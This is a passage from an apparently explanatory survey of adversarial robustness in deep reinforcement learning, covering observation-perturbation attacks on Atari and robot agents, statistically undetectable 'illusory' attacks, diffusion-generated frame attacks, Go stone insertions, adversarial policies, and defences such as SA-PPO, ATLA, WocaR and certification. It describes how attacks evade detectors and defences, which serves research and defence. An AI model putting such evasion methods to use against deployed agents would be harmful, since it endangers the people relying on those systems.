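SA-RL has trouble when the observation is an image, because its network must learn a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack that splits the work between a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which action to push the victim towards, and in an Atari game it has at most 18 to choose from. The actor uses the victim's gradients to compute a perturbation that pushes the victim towards that action, but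 this requires the victim's weights.

On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN agent normally scored 21. With an ε of 0.0002, the agent scored 20 under SA-RL, which had failed to learn a useful attack in the available training. Huang and colleagues' approach of making the preferred action less likely lowered the score to −10, and PA-AD lowered it to −21. On Road Runner, with an ε of 0.0005, PA-AD cut the score from 46,278 to 0.

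SA-RL does much better on the simulated robots, whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newly trained victims with the same limits. The victims in both comparisons had no special protection.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
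|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021** | | | | | |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| **Li and colleagues, 2025** | | | | | |
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
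| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Both learned attacks beat MAD on every robot, sometimes by thousands of points. In theory each can find the strongest attack, but in practice neither always does. PA-AD was stronger on Hopper in 2021 and much weaker in 2025. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can get stuck on a mediocre strategy like any other agent, so the victim's true worst-case score may be lower than any in the table. The same uncertainty applies to defences built on this framework. One response is to automate the search for a good attack. *WMAttack* (2026) searches over types of attack and their settings to find good attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment.

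The damage an attack does also depends on the task. Mohan and colleagues tested agents on a simulated moon landing and on highway driving, and averaged their returns over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.05. One landing agent kept only 59% of its normal return under the ten-step gradient attack, while every undefended highway agent kept at least 97% under every attack tried. These attacks all treated each observation separately, so a planned attack might still do serious harm on the highway.

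Some recent attacks need less access to the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by a different controller. The attacker trains a substitute on these recordings and uses it to search for perturbations, without practicing on the victim. The attacker must still read and change the victim's observations at every control step, which is probably the harder part outside a simulator.

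### Attacks that stay consistent over time

A perturbation that is invisible in one frame may be obvious in a sequence. If an attack makes an object appear to move left in one frame and right in the next, a detector that models how objects move can raise an alarm. Linking the perturbations from one step to the next can also defeat defences designed for noise that is independent from step to step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that most earlier work on robust agents had considered only independent noise.

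*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) limits how much an attack may change the statistics of everything the victim observes and does. If the limit is zero, no test on the victim's history can distinguish an attacked run from a normal one. The paper uses a one-step task to show how this limit restricts the attacker. The task starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that fits the state. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which lowers the victim's expected return from 1 to 0. But the victim then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, so it could notice the attack over many runs.

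An undetectable attacker lies whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 2. The victim then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as it would without an attack. The victim acts correctly only when the state is 2 and the attacker tells the truth, and its expected return is 1/6. So in this example the attacker can avoid all statistical detection and still reduce the victim's return by five-sixths.

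In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that limiting the change to each pixel is the wrong way to restrict attacks on agents that use camera images. In a driving simulator, a gradient attack with a limit of 15/255 covered the picture in visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. The best defences could clean up such noise. Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce a realistic frame that fits the preceding ones but has a different meaning. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing. Another shows the car an imagined journey in which it has already passed the crossing. SHIFT cut returns by more than 50% in various environments and got past every defence tested, including those that had withstood gradient attacks.

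That attacker is very powerful, since it knows the policy and its defences and receives the true state in real time. I also think SHIFT measures something different from the earlier attacks. When an ε of 0.001 makes an agent miss the ball in Pong, the information it needed was still on the screen and the policy failed to use it. But when an attacker convincingly erases a pedestrian, a careful human driver relying on the same video would drive on too. No change to the policy alone can fully solve this, and Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise suggest that protection may have to come from hardware and the wider system.

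### Two stones on a Go board

An attacker can't change a Go position imperceptibly, because every added stone is plainly visible. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore looked for changes that make no difference to the game. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour, in territory that already belonged to one of the players. They checked each stone using KataGo with 800 visits, and accepted it if it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass.

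An attack succeeded if the target engine chose a good move on the original board but, on the altered one, chose a move that cut its win probability by at least 50 percentage points. The original move also had to remain good on the altered board, which makes the mistakes easy for people to check. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits could capture a large white group. After the attack added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead.

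The researchers attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. By adding up to two stones, they found a blunder in every game when KataGo played with 25 visits or fewer, and in 68% of games at 50 visits. With only one added stone, the rate at 50 visits fell to 21%. A game counted as a success if the search found at least one bad position. At 50 visits, the search tried about 90,000 positions per game on average, so a randomly chosen pair of stones would very rarely cause a blunder.

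Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm all of the target's blunders when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because those mistakes were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones are recorded as the latest moves. In that record, KataGo has just wasted a turn, which it would not normally do, and an attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win.

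Lan and colleagues' own results suggest that the history matters, since they found that the network relied heavily on the last move. When they averaged its output over two versions of the record with different last moves, the one-stone attack's success rate on the network alone fell from 84% to 58%, and the two-stone attack's fell from 100% to 89%. Both versions still contained the odd moves, so we can't tell from this test how many blunders would remain with a natural history.

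The objection is strong if the added stones are meant as a way to win games, but weaker if they are meant as evidence about the network. A person can play sensibly from any legal position, however it arose, and would not abandon a winning capture because of two irrelevant stones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify such positions but had no systematic way to lead an engine into them. In a real game, an opponent would have to exploit the engine's weaknesses through legal moves alone.

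## Can an agent be trained or proved safe against altered observations?

Training can restore much of the return lost to an attack, and some agents have a proven lower bound on their return over a whole episode. Both results hold only for small changes to the observations, and newer attacks have lowered the scores of trained defences. Researchers had to adapt defences from image classification because an agent has no correct label to train towards and must withstand the attacker for a whole episode.

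### Why adversarial training did not carry over directly

The obvious first attempt was to attack the agent's observations during training and otherwise train as usual. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. An ordinary PPO agent had an average return of 3,168. Even without attacks after training, an agent attacked on half of its training steps reached 174, and one attacked on every step reached 6. In Pong, a DQN agent trained with attacks on half the frames scored 10 without an attack but still lost every point when attacked.

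The collapse probably happened partly because an agent collects its own training data. A robot that keeps falling over gathers little experience of walking, whereas a classifier gets the same training images however badly it performs. The attacks used in training were also too weak. When Zhang and colleagues returned to the approach in 2021, an agent trained this way on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, did learn the task and scored 5,241, but the strongest of six attacks reduced its score to 447.

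### Keeping the action steady

The 2020 paper's alternative lets the agent gather experience from true observations and adds a penalty if a small change to an observation would change its action. A bound on the harm an attacker can do motivates the penalty. For a policy π, with V its ordinary return and Ṽ its return under the strongest attack,

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

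As before, B(s) is the set of observations the attacker may show in state s. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of actions. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible one-step reward, where γ is the discount. If altered observations barely change what the agent does, they can't reduce its expected total reward by much.

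The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With a discount of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the return can vary by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if every permitted change shifts the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

SA-PPO applies the idea to robots, whose actions are continuous. The policy network outputs an average action μ(s), and the program draws the action from a normal distribution around it. For each state in the training data, SA-PPO looks for the permitted observation that moves μ furthest and adds the squared distance, scaled by the spread of the distribution, to the training loss. A plain gradient search can't start from the true observation, because the gradient of this distance is zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper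 bound on the distance, layer by layer through the network.

SA-DQN does the same for agents that choose from a list of actions. If a* is the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation, the penalty for a state is

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

where c is a small positive margin. The penalty stops falling once a* beats every other action by at least c on every permitted observation. The agent's own choice thus takes the place of the missing label, which makes SA-DQN very similar to adversarial training for a classifier. It keeps the action the same whether or not that action was a good one.

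RADIAL, a method from 2021, builds its training loss from bounds on the network's outputs. Suppose a unit in the network doubles one input and subtracts another, and the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1. The unit's output can then change by at most 0.3. RADIAL calculates such ranges layer by layer until it has a lower and upper bound for every output. The attacker cannot push an output outside these bounds, but they are often wider than necessary because they allow for combinations of values that no single observation could produce.

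These methods look very effective against gradient attacks. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, an SA-DQN agent won every point in Pong under a ten-step attack, while an ordinary DQN agent lost every point. Attacks that plan ahead do more damage. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested an SA-DQN agent on the Atari game Bank Heist with a limit of 3/255. The agent scored 1,245 without an attack and 1,176 under the ten-step attack, but only 489 under PA-AD, the attack in which a learned director chooses the action to push the victim towards. RADIAL's score fell from 1,178 to 508 under PA-AD.

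### Training against an attacker that learns

A steady network is little help if the policy itself passes close to danger. In the earlier grid example, an attacker beat an optimal policy that was stored in a table and used no neural network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) to address this. ATLA first freezes the agent and trains an SA-RL attacker against it. It then freezes the attacker, trains the agent on the altered observations, and repeats both steps.

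When the attacker's policy is held fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, so earlier observations and actions can help it work out its true state. On the small grid, a solver designed for such problems found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect. For the robots, the researchers used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

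Memory alone helped little. On the four-legged Ant, the worst result was −872 for an ordinary agent and −513 for an LSTM agent with ordinary training. ATLA raised the worst result to 33 without memory and to 716 with it. SA-PPO alone did better than either, at 2,511, and ATLA with both memory and a smoothness penalty reached 3,765. Ordinary agents seem vulnerable on this task both because their networks react too sharply to small changes and because their policies leave no room for error.

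ATLA needs extra runs in the environment to train the attacker, and the agent may learn to beat that particular attacker. PA-ATLA, a later version that trains against the PA-AD attack, produced a two-legged walker that hops on one leg. The walker scored well under attack, but Liang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the attacker used in training.

### Valuing a state by what an attacker could do next

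Their own method, WocaR, estimates the return under the strongest attack without training an attacker. It learns a second value W(s, a) for each state and action:

W(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′) ]

R is the reward, s′ the next state and E the average over possible next states. A(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted observation in s′ could lead the policy to choose. The program finds this set with the layer-by-layer bounds described above.

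For the delivery robot beside the canal, the ordinary Q-value of veering onto the bank is 10, the same as for driving on. W also accounts for the attacker's next move, which sends the robot into the canal, so W for veering is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. Training an agent to raise W as well as its ordinary return therefore favors keeping away from the bank.

WocaR also uses a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. Lin and colleagues used a similar criterion to choose when to attack. Because the bounds are loose, A(s′) usually contains some actions that no attacker could cause, which makes W too pessimistic if anything. But a neural network has to learn W from samples, so W can guide training but does not provide a guarantee. WocaR needed only half as many training steps as ATLA on three of four robots.

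### The same robot under the same attacks

HalfCheetah allows a direct comparison. The agent observes 17 numbers, which researchers put on a common scale, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.15 on that scale. The worst return in the table is the lowest average under any attack tried, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The 2022 results come from Liang and colleagues, and the 2025 results come from Li and colleagues, who trained 17 new agents with each method and reported the median agent's result.

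| Training | 2022, no attack | 2022, worst | 2025, no attack | 2025, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,048 | −213 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,780 | 1,443 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 2,674 | 4,739 | 1,327 |
| ATLA, with memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 2,576 | – | – |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,840 | – | – |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 4,269 | 4,723 | 2,270 |
| BAR-PPO | – | – | 4,837 | 3,181 |

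With every defence, the robot still runs forwards under attacks that make an ordinary agent run backwards. But how much of its return it keeps depends heavily on who runs the test and which attacks they use. In the 2021 ATLA paper, an agent with the same unattacked return of 6,157 kept 4,806 under the strongest of six attacks. PA-AD, an attack that was not among the six, reduced that to 2,576. WocaR kept 71% of its return in its developers' own test and 48% in the 2025 test.

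The ranking also changes from robot to robot. In the 2025 test, SA-PPO beat WocaR on Ant, with a worst return of 2,355 against 1,830, but the two were nearly equal on the two-legged Walker, at 997 and 1,064. Returns varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little. BAR-PPO, Li and colleagues' own method, had the best worst-case return on all four robots. It trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action as much as possible, instead of one that minimises the agent's return. Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and WocaR also did best when its own developers ran the test.

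### Certifying an action or a whole episode

None of these scores rules out a stronger attack. A certificate can, but it has to specify what it protects. The simplest kind protects one action by showing that its lowest possible Q-value under any permitted change to the current observation is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action. No such change can then alter the choice. If this holds at every step, the attacker can't affect the episode.

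Certificates for individual steps cover a whole episode only if every step is certified. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being certified, an episode of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of being certified throughout. An uncertified step may take the agent to a state that the unattacked run never reached, where the certificates from the rest of that run don't apply. Following every possible branch soon becomes impractical, because twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions each give about a million branches.

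Certifying every step is also stricter than necessary. In Pong, a changed action is harmless while the ball is far away. At a limit of 1/255, the SA-DQN agent that had learned its smoothness from gradient attacks won every point in Pong, while an ordinary DQN agent lost every point. The bounds certified none of either agent's actions, so the certification rate did not distinguish the two.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify the total return directly. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before choosing an action. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered observations, taken over every number in every observation. The attacker may use the whole budget on one crucial frame or spread it out.

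This resembles randomized smoothing for images, but the proof for images doesn't carry over. That proof compares two clouds of noisy images with the same shape, one shifted from the other. An attacker who reacts to earlier steps can change the shape of the second cloud. For example, the attacker might alter the second observation only if the noise on the first was positive, which would move half of the cloud and leave the other half in place. Certifying each step as if it were a separate image doesn't account for changes that depend on noise the agent has already added.

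Kumar and colleagues proved that reacting does not improve on the worst case after all. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then showed that, over all possible tasks and policies, no reacting attacker can do more harm than the worst case for one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. That attack is a plain shift, so the formula from image smoothing returns. If the noisy agent reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

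Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

With p = 95%, the guaranteed probability is 74% for a budget of σ and 36% for a budget of 2σ. The proof assumes that the attacker can see the noise already added but not the noise about to be added.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. Suppose σ is 0.2, the budget is 0.2 and the game screen is 84 by 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.001, the amount that often halved the scores of Huang and colleagues' agents, moves one frame a distance of 0.084. The budget covers five such frames. Attacking 1,000 frames would take a distance of about 2.7, more than thirteen times the budget, and the guaranteed probability would be practically zero. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger attacks but make the game harder to play.

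The guarantees are still useful for real agents. Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the Atari games Pong and Freeway and on two simple control tasks. On Pong and on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the proven lower bound on the defended agent's average return was higher than what undefended agents scored under a practical attack. CROP, a certification method published by Wu and colleagues in 2022, also extends randomized smoothing to trained policies. Liang and colleagues describe both methods as mainly theoretical and not as ways to train a robust agent.

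### Filters in front of the policy

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and try to clean its observations. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) average three processed versions of each observation. The first has random noise added. The second is the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal observations. The third comes from principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. They tested this defence on a DQN agent in a driving simulator, where each observation is a grid of 25 numbers.

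| Condition | Highway: return | Highway: collision rate | Merging: return | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| One-step attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| One-step attack, best single filter by return | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| One-step attack, all three averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

Averaging gives a large gain, but the test was too weak to show that the ensemble is robust. The attack takes a single gradient step against the undefended policy, ignoring the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could also compute the gradient through the autoencoder and the principal components, and average over the random noise. Similar attacks broke many image defences that had looked just as promising.

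RoAd-RL, the 2026 software library by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, runs many such filters through a common set of tests covering six agents, 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, and 115,200 episodes. Its attacks also target the policy without the filter, so its results give little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the filter. They do show how much harm a filter can do by itself. The scores below are shares of each agent's normal return, averaged over attack limits from 0 to 0.05, under the one-step or ten-step gradient attack. SAC is a training algorithm for continuous actions.

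| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last 3 observations | Rounding to 4 bits | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, DQN, one-step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| Moon landing, SAC, ten-step | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, one-step | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, ten-step | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean, so a landing craft steers by old information. Averaging recent observations was the most reliable filter for the moon landing. But averaging nearly halved the return of the SAC highway agent, which had needed no protection, although the library's developers describe the filter as consistently strong. A third highway agent, trained with PPO, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. Perhaps it does much the same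 thing whatever it observes, in which case its perfect score isn't evidence of robustness.

The two driving studies also disagree. The one-step attack cut a DQN agent's highway return by 81% in the ensemble study but by only 3% in RoAd-RL. Different attack sizes or training runs could explain the gap. A shared library such as RoAd-RL makes such conflicts easier to trace, but it doesn't yet include adversarial training or certified defences. The 2025 comparison on simulated robots is the closest thing to a common test of those methods.

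### When the attacker changes the action

The worst-case value also works for an attacker who tampers with actions after the policy has chosen them. In fact the calculation is easier, because the set of possible actions is known directly and the program needs no bounds on the network. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, learn a value that assumes the most harmful permitted change δ at every later step:

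Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

The agent trains on a weighted mix of this value and its ordinary value. In the version built on TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions, the two goals would sometimes change the network's weights in opposite directions, so the program removes the conflicting part of each update.

For the strongest of their four attacks, the researchers trained a new worst-case value for each finished policy and used it to choose the changes. This is a fairer test than the fixed attacks on the filters, but the attacker was still not trained by reinforcement learning. On Hopper, the defended PPO agent scored 3,413 without an attack and 2,575 under the strongest one, against 3,180 and 1,473 for ordinary PPO. On HalfCheetah, the defended TD3 agent scored 12,088 and 3,228, against 9,745 and 2,941 for ordinary TD3. The defended TD3 agent did better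 in both conditions but lost a larger share of its return under attack, so most of its advantage came from running better in the first place.

A smoothness penalty limits how much an altered observation can change the agent's action, and action-robust training could in principle complement it by limiting the harm the changed action does. Nie and colleagues tested only attacks on actions, so how well the two methods work together is an open question.

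### Changes outside the limit

Nearly all of these defences assume that the attacker can change each observation only by a limited amount. Ezgi Korkmaz has argued that agents trained against such attacks can remain sensitive to other kinds of change, including ones that look natural. Liang and colleagues cite this criticism in their account of smoothness penalties. They acknowledge that their own method covers only bounded changes, and that real attackers might use others, such as a conspicuous patch placed in view.

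Other results support Korkmaz. Adversarially trained image classifiers did much worse than an ordinary one in artificial fog, and the SHIFT attack, which redraws whole frames, got past every defence its developers tried. A smoothness penalty doesn't train the network to ignore a brighter screen or a slightly rotated camera if the change lies outside the permitted set. Widening the set to include every natural-looking change isn't a simple remedy, because some of those changes, such as a missing pedestrian, should affect what the agent does.

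## How can an opponent beat an agent by legal moves alone?

An opponent can win, even without playing well, by leading an agent into situations it handles badly. In one simulated contest, a robot that never got to its feet won 86% of its games against a trained runner. The robot controlled only its own body and did not tamper with the runner's observations.

### Zero-sum games and exploitability

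A two-player Markov game extends the Markov decision process to two agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Go fits this description, with each player waiting during the other's turn.

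If both players may randomise, the best average result that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest result to which player 2 can hold player 1. This number is the value of the game:

v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and u is player 1's expected return. The exploitability of player 2's policy is how much more than v a best-responding player 1 can get from it:

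exploitability(π₂) = max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) − v

In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0, because either player can guarantee an even result on average by choosing all three equally often. Suppose one player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
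| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Mixing the three choices only averages these gains, so no opponent can do better than constant paper. The player loses 0.1 a round to it, and this loss is the policy's exploitability. Constant paper is still a terrible strategy in general, since constant scissors beats it every time.

### A fixed victim is part of the environment

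When two agents learn by playing each other, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. An attacker avoids this problem if the victim's policy π stays fixed. For any state s and attacker's action a, the next state s′ then has a fixed probability,

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the victim's action and T is the game's own rule for the next state. As with the learned observation attacks, the attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It has to learn by trial even if it knows the rules perfectly, because it doesn't know how the victim will respond.

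Any adversary found this way gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response by definition does at least as well. The search gives no upper bound. In the example above, an attacker who tried only constant rock would have measured a gain of 0 and might have concluded that the player had no weakness.

### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested the idea on policies that other researchers had trained for contests between two simulated robots in MuJoCo. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend simulates a penalty kick. In Sumo, which has humanoid and four-legged Ant versions, a robot wins by staying up after its opponent falls. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

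The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against older versions of their opponents. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary from a random start for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. This training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

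In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of contests and the adversary won 86%. The adversary crumpled to the ground in a contorted position without trying to block, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversaries in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In humanoid Sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

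To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with fixed values from a typical starting position, so the runner could not see what its opponent was doing. They left both policies unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

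The runner needs to see an ordinary blocker, but it does far better against the adversary when it is blinded. Blinding the runner would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, so the adversary's body must have worked like an adversarial example, except that it altered the runner's observations by actually lying in that position.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the adversary's success in those games. In Kick and Defend they won as much as 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success there may come from its strangeness or from a kicker that often misses.

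Measurements inside the victims' networks lead to a similar conclusion. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a network's activations during games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to judge how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the most unusual activations, but the random opponent came close. Since the random opponent hardly ever won at most of the games, unusual activations can't be enough to cause defeat.

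The attack worked much less well in Ant Sumo than in humanoid Sumo. Through its joint positions, the adversary controls 15 of the victim's inputs in Ant Sumo and 24 in humanoid Sumo. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that agents become more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of their input, as linear classifiers do. But an Ant also stands on four legs, so the victims differ in stability as well as in how many of their inputs the adversary controls.

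They also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But the repaired runner could no longer deal with the ordinary blocker. A second runner, trained against both, lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% before the extra training. When the researchers repeated the attack on each repaired runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training apparently removed the original confusion, so the attacker had to rely on contact.

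Wang and colleagues point out that these victims performed below human level, and that in such simulations an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A Go player has no physical balance to lose, so it was unclear whether a very strong player of a board game would have similar weaknesses.

### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) attacked DeepMind's own AlphaZero-style Go agents. Their attacker, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent would choose moves as AlphaZero would, but the attacker's search takes the opponent's moves from the victim's policy head, so it looks for sequences of moves that work against that particular player. To save computation, it doesn't reproduce the victim's own search, so it can only approximately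 predict the moves of a victim that searches.

An untrained attacker loses nearly every game to a strong opponent and so learns little. Timbers and colleagues therefore started with a victim that ran one simulation per move, then raised this to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit version plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

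Without the gradual increase, the attacker won only about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another, both with 800 simulations. The two versions differed in how their value heads were trained. The version that lost more often to the attacker was the stronger player, winning about 77% of its games against the other. Timbers and colleagues conclude that a developer who compares agents only by playing them against each other may pick the more exploitable one. This is plausible, but a better training schedule improved the attack so much that the gap between 20% and 40% may partly reflect how well each attacker happened to learn.

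In small games, a program can calculate the exact best response and check the method against it. The attacker gained between 94.9% and 99.9% of the maximum possible against fairly good but imperfect players of the card game Goofspiel and small versions of the board game Scotland Yard.

Results for a large game, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, show how loose a lower bound on exploitability can be. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 1.26 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) a hand from a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. An older attack designed for poker had won 0.52 or 0.76 from the original Slumbot, depending on which bets the attack could make. When its designers barred it from betting or raising before the third round of betting, it won up to 4.02. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The 0.52 result therefore underestimated the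 original Slumbot's exploitability by a factor of more than seven.

### Telling an exploit from stronger play

An attacker can win often by being the better player, so a high win rate alone doesn't show that it has found a weakness. A copy of KataGo that was trained for longer, or allowed to search more deeply, could beat the original.

Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that third player beats the adversary. This loop could not occur if a single scale of playing strength decided every game. In You Shall Not Pass, the blinded runner does worse than the normal runner against an ordinary blocker, but it easily beats the adversary that defeats the normal runner. In Go, amateurs can beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained to defeat KataGo.

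Wang and colleagues also compare how much computation the attacker and the victim used, both in training and for each move. An adversary that needed as much training as its victim might just be another strong player. Using little computation is weaker evidence of an attack than a loop is, however, because somebody could find a more efficient way to train a generally strong Go program, which Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call an attack. The amount of computation matters more for judging the threat, since it determines who has the computing power to mount the attack.

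### Three measures of robustness

Exploitability is a poor measure of a Go engine's robustness. A perfect opponent would probably beat every existing engine almost every time, so exploitability would hardly distinguish a sound engine from a fragile one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three other measures that could also apply to other agents.

**Human robustness** means that the agent makes no disastrous mistakes that a person would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and may hand some of the engine's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The engine fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, such as a win instead of a loss. The observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to outplay the engine generally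 or foresee where it will fail. "Intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones the opponent can no longer save, which wastes moves but may happen to prevent an attack.

The standard applies only to a stated set of opponents. Without that restriction, no program could meet it, because one could invent an all-powerful opponent that resigns if it detects a human move and wins every other game.

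**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a given rate while using no more computation per move than the agent does. Suppose an engine took 1,000 GPU-days to train, and an adversary trained for 50 GPU-days wins 80% of games against it. The engine's robustness at that win rate is at most 50 GPU-days, or 5% of the computation used to train it. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on robustness.

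At a win rate of 50%, the limit cannot exceed the resources needed to train the agent itself, because an agent wins half of its games against an identical copy. An attacker who has the weights can make that copy without any training. The measure is therefore informative only when the attacker lacks the weights, and Tseng and colleagues assume gray-box access.

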